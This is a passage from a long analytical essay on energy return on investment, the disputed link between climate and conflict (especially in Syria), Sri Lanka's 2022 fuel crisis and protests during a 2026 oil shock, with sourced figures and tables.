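When EROI halves from 20 to 10, society loses only 5 per cent of the energy produced. It loses another 10 per cent when EROI halves again, and another 30 when it falls from 5 to 2. Hall (2017), in *Will EROI be Primary Determinant Economic Future*, therefore treats changes above about 10 as much less important than changes below it. Writers on energy call the steep part of the curve the "energy cliff". Resilience's *More than One Way to Fall off a Cliff* (2016) warns that common graphs of it can mislead. The horizontal axis shows EROI rather than time, so a steep curve doesn't mean a sudden fall, and the world would have a century to respond if EROI took that long to drop from 5 to 2.

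Estimates of EROI also depend on where the analyst stops counting. A figure for crude oil at the well is higher than one for petrol at the pump because it leaves out the energy that refineries and tankers use. University of Leeds' *Fossil fuels offer a poor return on energy investment* describes a 2019 study by Paul Brockway and colleagues that measured fossil fuels at the finished stage. They found a return of roughly 6, and perhaps as low as 3 for electricity, which implies net shares of about 83 and 67 per cent. The economy was still growing despite these low returns, so a return below 10 is a sign of collapse only if the threshold of 10 was measured at the same stage.

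### From falling returns to political violence

World3 stops short of politics, but Nafeez Ahmed, a British journalist and systems theorist, carries the argument further. Ahmed (2017), in *Failing States, Collapsing Systems*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. The world is getting less and less net energy from fossil fuels, because the remaining deposits take more energy to exploit.
2. Economies need energy to grow, so growth slows permanently.
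3. To make up the loss, companies extract fossil fuels faster, which speeds up climate change.
4. Economic and climate crises together damage food production.
5. Governments can no longer meet people's expectations, and protest and violence follow.

*The problem of falling net energy* (2017) quotes an article in which Ahmed argues that borrowing has kept growth going while the energy supporting it declined. In 2017 he expected violent conflict to spread to every continent within 30 years unless policy and public understanding changed, according to Resilience's *Fake News, Failed States* (2017). That forecast is hard to test, because most continents see some violent conflict in any decade.

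Net energy can rise even as EROI falls. If the world extracts 100 units of energy at an EROI of 20, it keeps 95. If it later extracts 150 units at an EROI of 10, it keeps 135. Ahmed's argument requires net energy to fall, or at least to grow too slowly for the economy, and a falling EROI alone can't show either.

Ahmed's last step, from hardship to violence, doesn't explain why some states broke down and others did not, because the net energy decline he describes is global. He says he doesn't reduce politics to energy, but he treats corruption and economic mismanagement as "surface" symptoms of a deeper physical cause. The neglect of the Qing granaries left China less able to cope with drought, which suggests that corruption and mismanagement matter more than he allows.

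### Whether renewables escape the decline

Ahmed has since become much more hopeful about energy. In *The Fossil Fuel Energy Cliff and the Great Oversimplification*, he rejects the claim that a shift to renewables must mean less energy. He was answering Nate Hagens, a podcaster on energy and ecology, who disputes that renewables can now return more energy than fossil fuels. In *The end of the world as we know it*, Musto describes a later paper in which Ahmed predicts that clean energy could become "superabundant" unless authoritarian governments and efforts to protect the fossil fuel industry derail the shift. This reverses part of his earlier argument, because politics can now determine the energy outcome as well as be harmed by it.

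Heinberg doubted that alternatives could make up for the loss of cheap fossil fuels. Warm puts renewables at around 17 per cent of world energy and argues that they have mostly added to fossil fuels rather than replaced them. Factories also use fossil fuels to make solar panels and wind turbines, so no one has yet shown that an industrial economy could run and maintain itself on renewables alone.

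Hall responds to economists who expect substitutes to solve the problem by arguing that poorer grades of a fuel take more energy to extract, and that once extraction takes as much energy as the fuel provides, no price can make it a source of energy. This is correct, and it limits the use of low-grade oil and coal. It hardly applies to solar power, because using sunlight today doesn't reduce tomorrow's supply.

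Solar panels and batteries are also manufactured goods, which tend to get cheaper as companies make more of them, whereas extraction tends to get more expensive as deposits run down. Both fell in price by more than 80% during the 2010s. Prices are an imperfect guide to EROI, because cheap coal power can make a panel cheap even if producing it takes a lot of energy. But they come close to measuring what drives the collapse in World3, which is how much other production a society must give up to get its energy. Panels and batteries need metals, so depletion could still raise their cost. Switching to other materials would soften the effect, as would recycling, because a worn-out battery still contains its metals, while burnt oil cannot be reused.

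How renewables compare with fossil fuels on EROI again depends on where the boundary is drawn. Counting the energy needed to build storage lowers the return on solar power, while comparing solar electricity with crude oil at the well overstates oil's relative return. In the 2019 estimates for finished fuels, fossil fuels had roughly the same returns as renewables. According to the University of Leeds, the researchers think a shift to renewables may halt or even reverse the overall decline. If so, fossil fuel depletion would make the transition more urgent but would not make a poorer world inevitable.

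Economies also need less energy for what they produce. The IMF's *Energy efficiency and fuel diversification help cushion the oil shock* (2026) reports that a dollar of output now takes roughly half as much energy as in 1980, while oil's share of the energy mix has fallen from about half in 1973 to less than a third. Ahmed's book includes a section on "the mythology of decoupling", and he has a point if decoupling means growing while using less energy in total. World energy use is far higher than in 1980, partly because people keep finding new uses for energy, including data centres. But his argument requires energy use and growth to be closely linked, and that link has weakened considerably.

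### What depletion can reveal about governments

World3 can't show that depletion brings down governments, because it doesn't model governments. Newer models often have the same gap. For example, *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026) omits political conflict, adaptation and substitution. The period that matters most for governments would probably begin when growth stops, which is also when World3's builders thought the model stopped being valid. After that, a government might ration fuel, tax the rich, invade a neighbour or lose an election, and each would change the economy's path.

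If depletion did slow growth, it would add to a known risk to regimes, which tend to end after periods of slow or negative growth. But a global slowdown would not be enough to predict which regimes are at risk, because states differ so much in capacity. A gradual decline would also leave more time for investment and reform than a sudden loss of fuel would.

Depletion most clearly threatens states that depend on oil or gas revenue. If such a state's fields run down, it loses income even when the rest of the world has plenty of fuel. Geologists can estimate roughly when the fields will run down. Whether the state then survives depends on how much it has saved, what else it can tax, and how many of its people rely on subsidies it can no longer afford.

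## Syria, and the evidence that climate change causes conflict

Depletion is slow and affects every country, so its political effects are hard to isolate. Droughts and heatwaves hit only some places, so researchers can compare those places with others. They have argued most about Syria, where a severe drought came shortly before the uprising of March 2011 and the civil war that followed. Even there, Bashar al-Assad's regime did not fall until December 2024, more than thirteen years after the uprising began.

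The best-known argument for a climate link comes from a 2015 article by Colin Kelley and colleagues, most of them earth scientists. They argued that greenhouse gas emissions made the drought more likely, that the drought drove farming families from the north-east into the cities, and that their arrival added to the pressures behind the unrest. Politicians, including Barack Obama, made similar claims. Kelley's co-author Richard Seager was more careful in remarks published by the Lamont-Doherty Earth Observatory: "We're not saying the drought caused the war." He argued that the drought had helped push a country under many other stresses into open conflict.

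In *Climate change and the Syrian civil war revisited*, Selby, Dahi and colleagues (2017) found that the evidence for every step of the argument was weak.

### Warming and the drought

The drought was severe in north-eastern Syria. In the rainy season of 2007 to 2008, Qamishli got a quarter of its usual rain and Deir ez-Zor got 12 per cent. But Selby and colleagues found that the drought lasted three years, not the five or six that some accounts gave, and that this one season accounted for most of its severity. Over the same three years, Aleppo, Damascus and Homs had more rain than usual, and Dara'a, the southern town where mass protests began, had close to its normal amount.

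Kelley's group estimated that human influence had made such a drought more than twice as likely. They found a long-term drying trend across the Fertile Crescent, calculated how much it raised the odds of an extreme drought, and checked that climate models produce a similar trend. Selby and colleagues object that this region includes land in 14 countries besides Syria, and that only five of its 25 rainfall stations show a significant drying trend, even by a lenient standard. The region as a whole had no significant trend before 1999. Much of the apparent drying comes from one dry decade in a place where rainfall has always varied widely.

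*The Syrian Climate-Migration-Conflict Nexus* (Angermayr, Anthony and colleagues, 2023), a review of research on the dispute, summarises the replies to this criticism. Kelley's group maintained that the recent drying was outside the range of natural variation. The water researcher Peter Gleick objected that Selby's group had looked only at rainfall, although drought also depends on temperature, soil moisture and groundwater. This is a good point, because hotter air dries the soil faster even when rainfall stays the same. The political scientist Cullen Hendrix agreed with much of Selby's critique but still found the evidence for a climate signal convincing.

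Even if warming did double the odds of a drought like Syria's, about half of such droughts would have happened without it, and no one could tell whether Syria's was one of them.

### The number of people displaced

Kelley's group wrote that the drought had displaced as many as 1.5 million people. Selby and colleagues traced the figure to one Syrian official in a short news report, and suspect that he meant the number of people affected, which the United Nations put at 1.3 million. The UN estimated, based on Syrian government figures, that 40,000 to 60,000 families had migrated, or roughly 200,000 to 500,000 people. Some of them would have left anyway, since people had been leaving the north-east for years.

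Syria's cities were also growing because about 1.5 million Iraqi refugees had arrived and natural population growth had added about as many people again. Selby roughly calculated that the extra migration from the north-east made up between 4 and 12 per cent of urban growth from 2003 to 2010, whereas Kelley's group had implied about half.

Farmers had suffered several shocks besides the drought. In May 2008, the government ended fuel subsidies, and fuel prices rose by 342 per cent overnight. A year later it ended fertiliser subsidies, and fertiliser prices at least tripled. A new law let landowners evict tenants immediately, and a late frost damaged the 2008 wheat crop. Selby and colleagues conclude that these economic changes probably drove more people off the land than the drought did, partly because most wheat in the worst-affected province grew on irrigated land.

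These causes may not be so neatly separable. Farmers need fuel to pump water from wells, and they need to pump more when the rain fails. Expensive fuel would therefore have hurt them most during a drought, and the drought would have done less harm if fuel had stayed cheap.

Either way, government policy had a large effect on how much damage the drought did. According to Angermayr and colleagues, Marwa Daoudy found that drought and falling crop yields raised the risk of conflict in Syria and Sudan but not in Morocco, where the government supported small farmers. Similarly, the early Qing kept their granaries full, while their successors did not.

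### The migrants and the uprising

The last step, from migration to revolt, has the least support. Kelley's group quoted a single displaced farmer. Christiane Fröhlich, one of Selby's co-authors, conducted 32 interviews with Syrian refugees in Jordan, and only one interviewee said that migrants from the north-east played any part in the early unrest. Others recalled that the migrants kept out of politics and went home when the trouble started. Gleick criticised the small number of interviews and the way Fröhlich chose the participants. Migrants who had gone back to the north-east were also less likely to end up in a Jordanian camp, where most interviews took place.

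In March 2011, local leaders in Dara'a gave the government 13 demands. They wanted the governor removed, more political freedom, cheaper fuel and the repeal of new rules on land sales, but did not mention drought or migrants. This is only modest evidence against a role for the drought, because protesters usually make demands that a government can meet. The demands do suggest that people were angry about how the state had treated them. Violence by the security forces from 22 March then drew more people into the protests.

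In 2020, Ash and Obradovich tested the link with satellite images, using brighter lights at night as a sign that people had moved into an area. According to Angermayr and colleagues, the study found no extra risk of protest in the areas that suffered most from the drought. Sunni Arab areas where the lights had grown brighter did see more protest, which fits the idea that migrants strengthened existing grievances. But the nationwide association disappeared once the researchers controlled for other factors. Brighter lights can also mean that an area has more Iraqi refugees or more electricity.

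Hendrix (2017) found that Kelley's group had done "very little to substantiate" the claim that the drought caused the conflict. Selby's group do not claim the drought had no effect, and they think the claim that it contributed in some unspecified way is impossible to disprove. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre finds only limited evidence in general that climate migration raises the risk of conflict, except in regions such as the Sahel, where herders and farmers compete for land and water.

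*Neoliberal economic policies as a root cause of forced migration* cites work by Abel and colleagues, who found that climate affected the outbreak of conflict in West Asia mainly between 2010 and 2012, when many countries there were already in political upheaval. This suggests that drought may worsen a political crisis that has other causes, a much weaker claim than the popular account of Syria makes.

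### How researchers separate climate from everything else

A single case can't show what would have happened without the drought, so researchers also look for patterns across many places. The obvious comparison, between hot countries and cool ones, is misleading. Nigeria has had more civil conflict than Norway, but the two also differ in wealth, history and institutions, and no list of adjustments can cover every difference. Hsiang, Burke and Miguel (2013), in *Quantifying the Influence of Climate on Human Conflict*, therefore used only studies that compare a place with itself at different times. The general model is

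conflict(i,t) = β × climate(i,t) + μ(i) + θ(t) + ε(i,t)

where i is the place and t is the period. The constant μ absorbs everything lasting about a place, such as its geography. The constant θ absorbs whatever affects all places in the same period, and ε is the remaining error. What is left is β, the change in conflict when a place is hotter or drier than usual for that place. Since rebels can't influence the weather, a clear association probably reflects an effect of weather on conflict and not the reverse.

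Adding controls can make the estimate worse. If heat ruins a harvest and the lost income leads to fighting, a model that holds income constant will leave out the effect it is supposed to measure.

Hsiang and colleagues combined 60 studies and found that for each standard deviation of change towards hotter weather or more extreme rainfall, conflict between groups rose by 14 per cent and violence between individuals by 4 per cent. A standard deviation is roughly an ordinary year-to-year change. They expected most inhabited places to warm by two to four standard deviations by 2050.

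In a 2014 critique, Halvard Buhaug and colleagues objected to how the reviewers had selected and combined the studies. Some studies shared much of the same data, so they were not independent evidence, and others measured such different kinds of climate and conflict that their average had no clear meaning. With a modified selection, Buhaug's group found the evidence mixed and inconclusive. Hsiang and his co-authors defended their result in *Reconciling climate-conflict meta-analyses* (2014).

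Burke and colleagues' estimate of the effect of heat on group conflict rose slightly and then fell by more than half. *Climate and Conflict* (Burke, Hsiang and Miguel, 2014) put it at 11.3 per cent. *New Evidence on the Economics of Climate and Conflict* (Burke, Ferguson and colleagues, 2025), published when many more studies were available, reported a median of about 5 per cent. The figures below are for higher temperatures alone, so the first row is lower than the 2013 headline result.

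| Year of review | Rise in group conflict per standard deviation of heat | Rise in violence between individuals |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 10% | 3% |
| 2014 | 11.3% | 2.4% |
| 2025 | 5% | 2% |

The projections for 2050 have fallen even further. Multiplying out the 2013 headline figures gives a rise in group conflict of 28 to 56 per cent. Burke, Hsiang and Miguel, in *Climate change and conflict*, now project 4.9 to 9.8 per cent. The effect has persisted as the evidence has grown, which counts against Buhaug's more sceptical reading, but the first estimates were much too high.

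These percentages are also relative to a risk that is usually small. If a country has a 4 per cent chance of civil conflict in a given year, a 10 per cent rise takes it to 4.4 per cent. Most civil conflicts don't destroy the state. None of these reviews measured the effect on state collapse, but if collapse had been 10 per cent more common between 1960 and 2007, there would have been about 19 cases instead of 17.

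### Why yearly weather is a poor guide to decades of warming

Most of these studies measure the effects of unusual weather, whereas global warming changes average conditions over decades. A farmer can do little about one bad harvest except sell animals, borrow or leave. Over thirty years, the same farmer might dig a well, change crops or find a job in town, and studies of yearly weather would then overstate the effect of warming. But damage can also build up as wells run dry and families use up their savings, in which case those studies would understate the effect.

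Burke and colleagues report that estimates of climate's effect on conflict tend to be larger when they cover longer periods, so people evidently do not adapt automatically. But the effect is harder to isolate over decades, because more other things change too.

The method also cannot detect worldwide effects. θ removes whatever happens everywhere at once, including the part of global warming that all places share and any worldwide rise in food prices. A study of this kind can find that a drought in one district leads to fighting there and still miss the unrest that a failed harvest causes in importing countries on another continent.

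Researchers have tended to study places that already have a lot of conflict, which could make the link between climate and conflict look more general than it is. *Climate-related disasters and temperature extremes are not associated with conflict risk* (Ide, Koren and Derrick, 2026) covers Fiji, Solomon Islands and Vanuatu, which are highly vulnerable to climate change and have had political crises. It found no link between disasters or extreme temperatures and social conflict there.

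A much broader study from May 2026 did find a link between climate and conflict. Inside Climate News' *Some Climate Shocks Can Increase the Likelihood of War* describes an analysis of armed conflicts from 1950 to 2023 and two natural climate cycles, El Niño and the Indian Ocean Dipole, which shift rainfall across whole regions. The risk of conflict rose especially where drought passed a critical threshold in vulnerable areas, including parts of Africa and South-East Asia. The two results are compatible if drought raises the risk of conflict mainly where it is extreme and people have few other ways to make a living.

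### What the experts agree on

In 2019, Katharine Mach and colleagues published the results of a structured expert judgement, in which specialists give separate estimates and then discuss their differences. The 11 experts included Burke, Buhaug and Hendrix, who had disagreed in print. All 11 agreed that climate had affected armed conflict within countries. Their best estimates of the share of conflict risk influenced by climate over the past century ranged from 3 to 20 per cent.

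The experts ranked low economic development, weak state capacity, inequality between groups and a recent history of violence well above climate. They gave a 26 per cent chance that 4 degrees of warming would substantially increase the risk of conflict. Their estimates are informed opinions and vary widely. The Joint Research Centre concludes, with high confidence, that other factors have so far had larger direct effects on conflict than climate variability.

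Climate can still matter despite its ranking, because it can act through the factors ranked above it. The Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *Climate and Conflict* (2025) finds strong evidence for such indirect effects, while the idea that climate directly causes conflict has drawn more criticism. For example, poverty may leave people with less to lose by joining a rebellion, and a weak state may be unable to stop one.

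If lost income links bad weather to violence, programmes that replace that income should weaken the link. Burke, Hsiang and Miguel describe a rural job guarantee in India that reduced the effect of poor monsoons on an armed rebellion. In Mexico, cash payments to poor families weakened the link between heat and murder, though the link returned to its original strength within five years. In an older example from China, droughts led to fewer peasant revolts after farmers adopted the drought-resistant sweet potato.

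### Elections, coups and democracy

Climate strain may affect politics without leading to war. Truthdig's *Politicians Will Feel the Heat From Rising Temperatures* describes Nick Obradovich's research on heat and election results, which tested whether hotter weather makes voters replace their leaders sooner. If it does, governments would lose power more often, but through ordinary elections.

A disaster could make a coup more likely by discrediting the government, or less likely immediately afterwards by wrecking the roads and communications that plotters need.

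Beacham, Hafner-Burton and Schneider (2024) found in *Climate Change, Political Conflict, and Democratic Resilience* that repeated climate shocks significantly reduce the quality of democracy. In their account, the shocks increase unrest, and governments respond with repression. This kind of decline could leave the state's capacity intact and might even enlarge the police and the army. It matters here mainly because it could turn full democracies into mixed regimes, which have broken down more often.

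### Extreme warming and tipping points

Past weather is least useful for predicting the effects of the most severe warming, because there are no comparable cases. *Climate Change, Conflict, and the Risk of Economic Collapse in Africa* (Ferguson, Burke and colleagues, 2025) models one way in which moderate effects could become severe. In the model, heat slows growth and increases fighting, fighting slows growth further, and poverty makes more fighting likely. Some countries could then become trapped in high conflict with shrinking economies.

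On a high-emissions path, they estimate that warming would raise the incidence of conflict in Africa by 5.1 percentage points, more than doubling a risk of 4 per cent. About 82 per cent of the increase comes from the interaction between conflict and growth, so without it the rise would be less than one point. They also project that the share of African countries whose economies shrink over the century would rise by 12.2 percentage points. Both estimates are very uncertain, ranging from 0.2 to 13 points for conflict and from 2 to 27.5 for shrinking economies. "Economic collapse" in the paper means a long period of negative growth, which a state can survive.

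Luke Kemp and colleagues argued in *Climate Endgame* (2022) that researchers had neglected the worst possible outcomes of climate change, including worldwide societal collapse. About 30 million people then lived in places with an average annual temperature above 29 degrees Celsius. Kemp's group reported that the number could reach 2 billion by 2070 if emissions and population both grew quickly, and that many of the hottest places would be in politically fragile states. They proposed a research programme but did not estimate how likely collapse was. Matthew Burgess and colleagues replied that climate research already relied heavily on extreme emissions scenarios that were becoming less plausible. The two positions are partly compatible, because warming could be severe even with moderate emissions if the climate is more sensitive than expected.

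Climate tipping points are one reason to take that possibility seriously. A tipping point is a threshold beyond which part of the climate system keeps changing by itself and is hard to restore. One such part is the Atlantic overturning circulation, a system of currents that carries warm water north. If it collapsed, north-western Europe would become much colder and tropical rains would shift, which would damage farming in rich and poor countries at the same time. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, had medium confidence in 2021 that no abrupt collapse would happen before 2100, though some later studies are less reassuring. No modern state has been through such a change, so forecasts of its political effects have to rely more on reasoning than on data.

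### Whether the evidence applies to rich states

Frontier AI companies are concentrated in the United States and China, while much of the evidence on climate and civil conflict comes from poorer countries where many people farm. A failed harvest does far more harm in those countries, as it did in Qing China, than in a rich state that can import grain.

Burke, Ferguson and colleagues (2024), in *Will Wealth Weaken Weather Wars?*, tested whether wealth weakens the link between heat and armed conflict in Africa. They divided the continent into a grid and compared temperature and conflict in each square from 1989 to 2019, along with local wealth and national income. The link was much weaker in countries with a higher national income. If people fought less only because they had more to lose, local wealth should matter most. Burke and colleagues think the role of national income suggests that richer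 states are better at protecting people from shocks or at stopping rebellions early.

This supports the view that rich states are safer, but it doesn't show how much safer they are. Even the richest countries in the sample are far poorer than the United States, and richer countries tend to have other advantages, such as better institutions. Civil wars are also so rare in rich countries that there is little data from which to estimate the risk.

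Official lists of countries at risk show a similar divide. In 2021, American intelligence agencies named 11 countries where they were particularly worried about the effects of climate change, including Afghanistan, Haiti, Iraq and Pakistan. None of the 11 was a leading developer of AI. The agencies' annual threat assessment of March 2025 did not mention climate change, which probably reflects a new administration's priorities more than new evidence.

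Conflict in poor countries can still affect politics in rich ones. More than a million people applied for asylum in the European Union in 2015, many of them Syrians, and disputes over their arrival influenced elections in several countries. No European state lost control of its territory as a result. AI companies are more likely to face a change of policy after such an election than the failure of the state they work in.

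## Fuel shortages and falling governments: Sri Lanka in 2022 and the oil shock of 2026

Sri Lanka's president fled the country in July 2022, after months in which drivers queued for hours or days to buy petrol. Few recent governments have fallen so clearly during an energy shortage. Oil was still for sale on the world market, but Sri Lanka imports all of its oil and had run out of foreign currency to pay for it.

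### How Sri Lanka ran out of dollars

For years Sri Lankan governments had borrowed heavily abroad and relied on tourism, exports and money sent home by workers overseas for the dollars to repay these loans. Bombings at Easter 2019 killed more than 250 people and drove tourists away. Gotabaya Rajapaksa won the presidency that November and immediately cut taxes, lowering value-added tax from 15 to 8 per cent. State revenue fell from about 12 per cent of GDP in 2019 to about 9 per cent in 2020, when the pandemic also stopped tourism almost completely.

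Rating agencies downgraded the country's debt, and foreign investors stopped buying its bonds. For two years the government refused to ask the International Monetary Fund (IMF) for a loan. Instead, the central bank printed money to cover the deficit and spent its reserves on repaying debt and supporting the rupee.

In the spring of 2021, Rajapaksa banned imports of chemical fertiliser. He presented this as a move to organic farming, though it also saved dollars. Rice and tea harvests then fell sharply. Tea is one of Sri Lanka's main exports, and the country now had to buy rice from abroad, so the ban probably lost more foreign currency than it saved. The government lifted most of the ban in November 2021, too late for the main growing season.

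Sri Lanka's foreign reserves stood at about $7.6 billion at the end of 2019. In May 2022, the finance minister told parliament that less than $50 million of what remained was usable. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had also pushed up the price of oil. Power stations ran short of fuel, and by the end of March power cuts lasted up to 13 hours a day. On 12 April the government suspended payments on most of its foreign debt, the first default in the country's history.

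The rise in world oil prices came late in this sequence. Many other poor oil importers paid the same prices in 2022 and their governments survived, so oil prices can't explain the fall of Sri Lanka's government without the tax cuts, the debt and the fertiliser ban.

### The fall of the Rajapaksas

Protests spread in March 2022, and on 3 April almost the whole cabinet resigned. The prime minister, the president's brother Mahinda, resigned on 9 May, the day his supporters attacked a protest camp in Colombo and set off a wave of retaliation. In late June the government stopped selling fuel to private motorists. Crowds took over the president's residence on 9 July, and four days later President Rajapaksa flew out of the country. He resigned by email from Singapore.

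Parliament then elected Ranil Wickremesinghe, the acting president, to finish the term, as the constitution provides. Troops cleared the main protest site two days later. Many protesters had also wanted a new constitution, which they did not get. Police, courts and tax offices kept working, although hospitals lacked medicines and schools closed for weeks. The government had fallen without regime change or state failure. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled that the Rajapaksa brothers and other officials had violated the public's trust by mismanaging the economy.

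After the protests, voters also rejected the Rajapaksas. Their party and its allies had won 145 of the 225 seats in parliament in 2020, but in 2024 the party won 3.

The IMF approved a loan of about $3 billion in March 2023, in return for higher taxes, debt restructuring, and energy prices that cover costs. The economy recovered fairly quickly. According to Daily FT's *IMF completes EFF reviews, commends Sri Lanka, pushes reforms*, it grew by 5 per cent in 2025, and reserves reached $7 billion by the end of March 2026. By then Sri Lanka was facing another oil shock.

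### Food prices, fuel subsidies and riots

Researchers have looked for a general link between prices and unrest. In *The Food Crises and Political Instability in North Africa and the Middle East* (2011), Marco Lagi, Karla Bertrand and Yaneer Bar-Yam plotted the dates of food riots and of the Arab uprisings against the UN's monthly index of world food prices. The events clustered around two peaks in the index, in 2008 and in 2010 to 2011. They concluded that unrest becomes likely when the index passes about 210, where 100 is the average for 2002 to 2004. They had warned the US government of the danger in December 2010, four days before a Tunisian street vendor set himself on fire and the uprisings began.

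That was an impressive warning, but two price peaks are very little evidence for an exact threshold. The index then stayed close to 210 or above it for most of the next two years, so it was little help in predicting when unrest would come. It is also the same everywhere, so it can't explain why Tunisia's ruler fell and Morocco's king did not. Lagi and his co-authors treated food prices as the trigger and accepted that protesters had older grievances.

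Fuel prices vary more from country to country, because governments set or subsidise many of them. Neil McCulloch, Davide Natalini, Naomi Hossain and Patricia Justino used these differences in *An exploration of the association between fuel subsidies and fuel riots* (2022), which combined a database of riots drawn from news reports with data on domestic fuel prices. Between 2005 and 2018, 41 countries had at least one riot over fuel. Large jumps in the domestic price made riots more likely.

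They also found that unrest is linked to how governments set fuel prices. A government that fixes the pump price protects drivers while the world price rises, but the subsidy grows until the state can't afford it. The government then has to raise the price sharply, and people riot. When governments let the price follow the market, it rises in many small steps, which seem to cause less trouble.

The study shows an association, part of which may have another explanation. Governments tend to cut subsidies when they are already short of money, so some of the anger may be about lost jobs, inflation or corruption. The data also leave out riots that reporters missed, and a riot is a much less serious event than the fall of a government.

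### The fiscal trap

When the world price rises, a government that controls fuel prices can pass the increase on and risk protests, or it can pay the difference and add to its debt. The yearly cost of paying the difference is

S = Q × (P × e − D)

where Q is the number of barrels the country uses, P is the world price in dollars, e is the price of a dollar in local currency, and D is what buyers pay per barrel in local currency. Taxes and refining costs are left out.

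Suppose a dollar costs 100 rupees, oil costs $70 a barrel and buyers pay 7,000 rupees, so there is no subsidy. If oil rises to $114 and the government holds the domestic price, it pays 4,400 rupees on every barrel. If lenders then worry about the growing debt and the price of a dollar rises by 10 per cent, the subsidy rises by 26 per cent to 5,540 rupees, although oil still costs $114. The larger subsidy adds to the debt, which can weaken the currency again.

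Most governments first responded to the 2026 oil shock with relief. The World Bank policy brief *Responding to the Global Shock from the War in the Middle East* (Artuc, Do and colleagues) counted more than 50 countries that had cut, or were considering cutting, taxes on fuel, electricity or food. India was giving up $1.68 billion a month in revenue, South Africa $350 million and Vietnam $270 million. Evidence from Argentina and Brazil suggests that 70 to 100 per cent of a fuel tax cut reaches buyers. But fuel tax cuts help the owner of a large car more than someone who takes the bus, and governments find them hard to reverse.

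Artuc and colleagues recommend cash payments to poor households instead. These cost less and leave the price high enough to discourage waste, but they require a list of poor households and a way to pay them, which the weakest states often lack. Governments can also ration fuel, as Sri Lanka did in 2022 with a code that drivers scanned at the pump. Rationing limits how much fuel a country has to import, but it leads to longer queues and a black market.

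### The oil shock of 2026

On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and Iran responded by closing the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow exit from the Persian Gulf. Ship transits fell by about 95 per cent, according to Artuc and colleagues. The World Bank's *Strait of Hormuz disruption sends oil prices surging* called the disruption the largest oil market shock in history. From March to September, world oil supply averaged 8 million barrels a day, or more than 7 per cent, less than a year earlier, according to International Energy Agency figures reported in Xinhua's *Global oil market expected to return to surplus in Q4* (2026).

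Much of what was written about the shock in the spring and early summer is out of date, because the war resumed after a truce. The war dates below come mainly from Xinhua's *Timeline* (2026). Xinhua is a Chinese state agency, but ABC News' *How the US-Iran ceasefire and MOU broke down* (2026) gives a similar account of the truce and its failure. Prices are for Brent crude, the benchmark for much of the world's oil. Brent averaged $69 a barrel in 2025, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026).

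| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 February | US and Israeli strikes kill Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei |
| 3 March | A naval commander of Iran's Revolutionary Guards declares the strait under full Iranian control |
| 8 April | Iran and the United States agree on a two-week ceasefire |
| 12 April | President Trump announces a US naval blockade of the strait |
| May | Lost oil production in the region peaks at 10.9 million barrels a day |
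| 18 June | The two countries sign a memorandum that allows 60 days for a final agreement |
| Late June | Brent falls to nearly $70 |
| 8 July | The US strikes 80 Iranian targets, and Trump declares the ceasefire over |
| 17 August | The 60 days expire without an agreement |
| 9 September | Brent futures pass $100 for the first time since 24 July |
| 15 September | Brent's spot price reaches $131 after attacks on a Saudi pipeline |
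| October | Brent averages $124 for the month |
| 2 December | Brent trades at about $96 after tankers strike mines in the strait |

The September threshold comes from *Brent crude rises above $100 a barrel as Middle East conflict intensifies* (Munroe and Mukherjee, 2026). *EIA, petrol fiyatı tahminlerini üst üste dördüncü ayda da yükseltti* (Anadolu Ajansı) gives the October average and reports that, adjusted for inflation, it was the highest since July 2022. The December price comes from *Oil Gains As Iran Sabre-Rattling Intensifies But Hormuz Flows Remain Intact* (Ship & Bunker, 2026).

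The price was highest in October, although the Gulf's crude exports had almost recovered. Tanker owners were charging more to sail under attack, and refined fuels such as diesel remained scarce. Exports slipped again in November, to about 80 per cent of the pre-war level. According to Associated Press' *Oil is still flowing from the Mideast* (2026), about two-thirds of this oil left on tankers that crossed the strait at night along a US-protected lane, with their tracking systems and the crews' phones switched off. The tankers then transferred their cargo to other ships in the Gulf of Oman. By early December, 26 seafarers had died in the war.

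### Protests, a minister's removal and no failed state

Public anger over fuel prices led to a first wave of protests by June and another in September. *Falling energy prices won't defuse rising risk of civil unrest*, a late-June Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg, covers the first wave. *Rising Fuel Prices Set Off Anger and Protests Around the World* (Cave, 2026) and ynet's *Burning tires, empty pumps* (2026) survey the September wave.

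| Country | Strain | Reaction | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | Gas rationing; power cuts four or five times a day in a garment district | Opposition rallies | Cave |
| Guatemala | High fuel prices | Marches in the capital; cars burnt in a nearby city | Cave |
| Indonesia | Petrol and cooking gas shortages; rationing by number plate in Makassar | Protest by taxi drivers; pro-government groups broke up a student rally | Cave |
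| Kenya | Higher energy and living costs | Protests by June | BNN Bloomberg |
| Philippines | Fishermen and bus drivers unable to cover fuel costs | Marches and stoppages; payments of about $80 to drivers | Cave |
| Portugal | Record diesel price | Slow-driving protests; a convoy blocked roads near a refinery | Cave |
| Syria | Government raised fuel prices by up to 40 per cent | Several days of protests; burning tyres on main roads | ynet |

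None of these protests had brought down a national government when Cave and ynet wrote in mid-September. The most senior official to lose office was Bolivia's economy minister, José Gabriel Espinoza. Protesters had blocked highways there in June, and parliament censured Espinoza after a cut in the diesel subsidy and forced him out in August, according to 24EcoNews' *Diesel subsidy cut triggers cabinet collapse* (2026). Despite that headline, the government did not fall. President Rodrigo Paz stayed in office and promoted the deputy minister for the treasury.

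The demonstrators in Syria that ynet describes were asking the authorities to respond to their demands, though of the countries on the list, Syria is where one might most have expected worse. Its government was less than two years old and was trying to rebuild after a long civil war. The protests began within hours of the price rise, the kind of sudden jump that McCulloch and his co-authors found dangerous.

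The war cut off much of the income of oil exporters around the Gulf. The EIA estimates that between March and July Iraq lost an average of 2.6 million barrels a day of production, equal to 60 per cent of its February output, and that Kuwait lost 57 per cent. Kuwait has one of the world's largest sovereign wealth funds, while Iraq depends on oil for most of its budget and has much less saved. Iraq had the steepest rise in protest among emerging economies over the year to June, according to the risk consultancy Verisk Maplecroft. Drivers there were queuing for fuel in September, although production had largely recovered by then. The Iraqi state had survived five months of losses as large as those that the slow decline of its oil fields would take decades to cause.

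Some political effects may appear only in elections. Israel's finance minister cut petrol tax until 31 October, and critics pointed out that the country was due to vote on 27 October. Hossain, one of McCulloch's co-authors, told Cave that inflation was pushing voters to the right because centrist governments seemed unable to protect them. This will be hard to test, because voters who turn against a government in a year like 2026 usually have several reasons.

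### Sri Lanka's second shock

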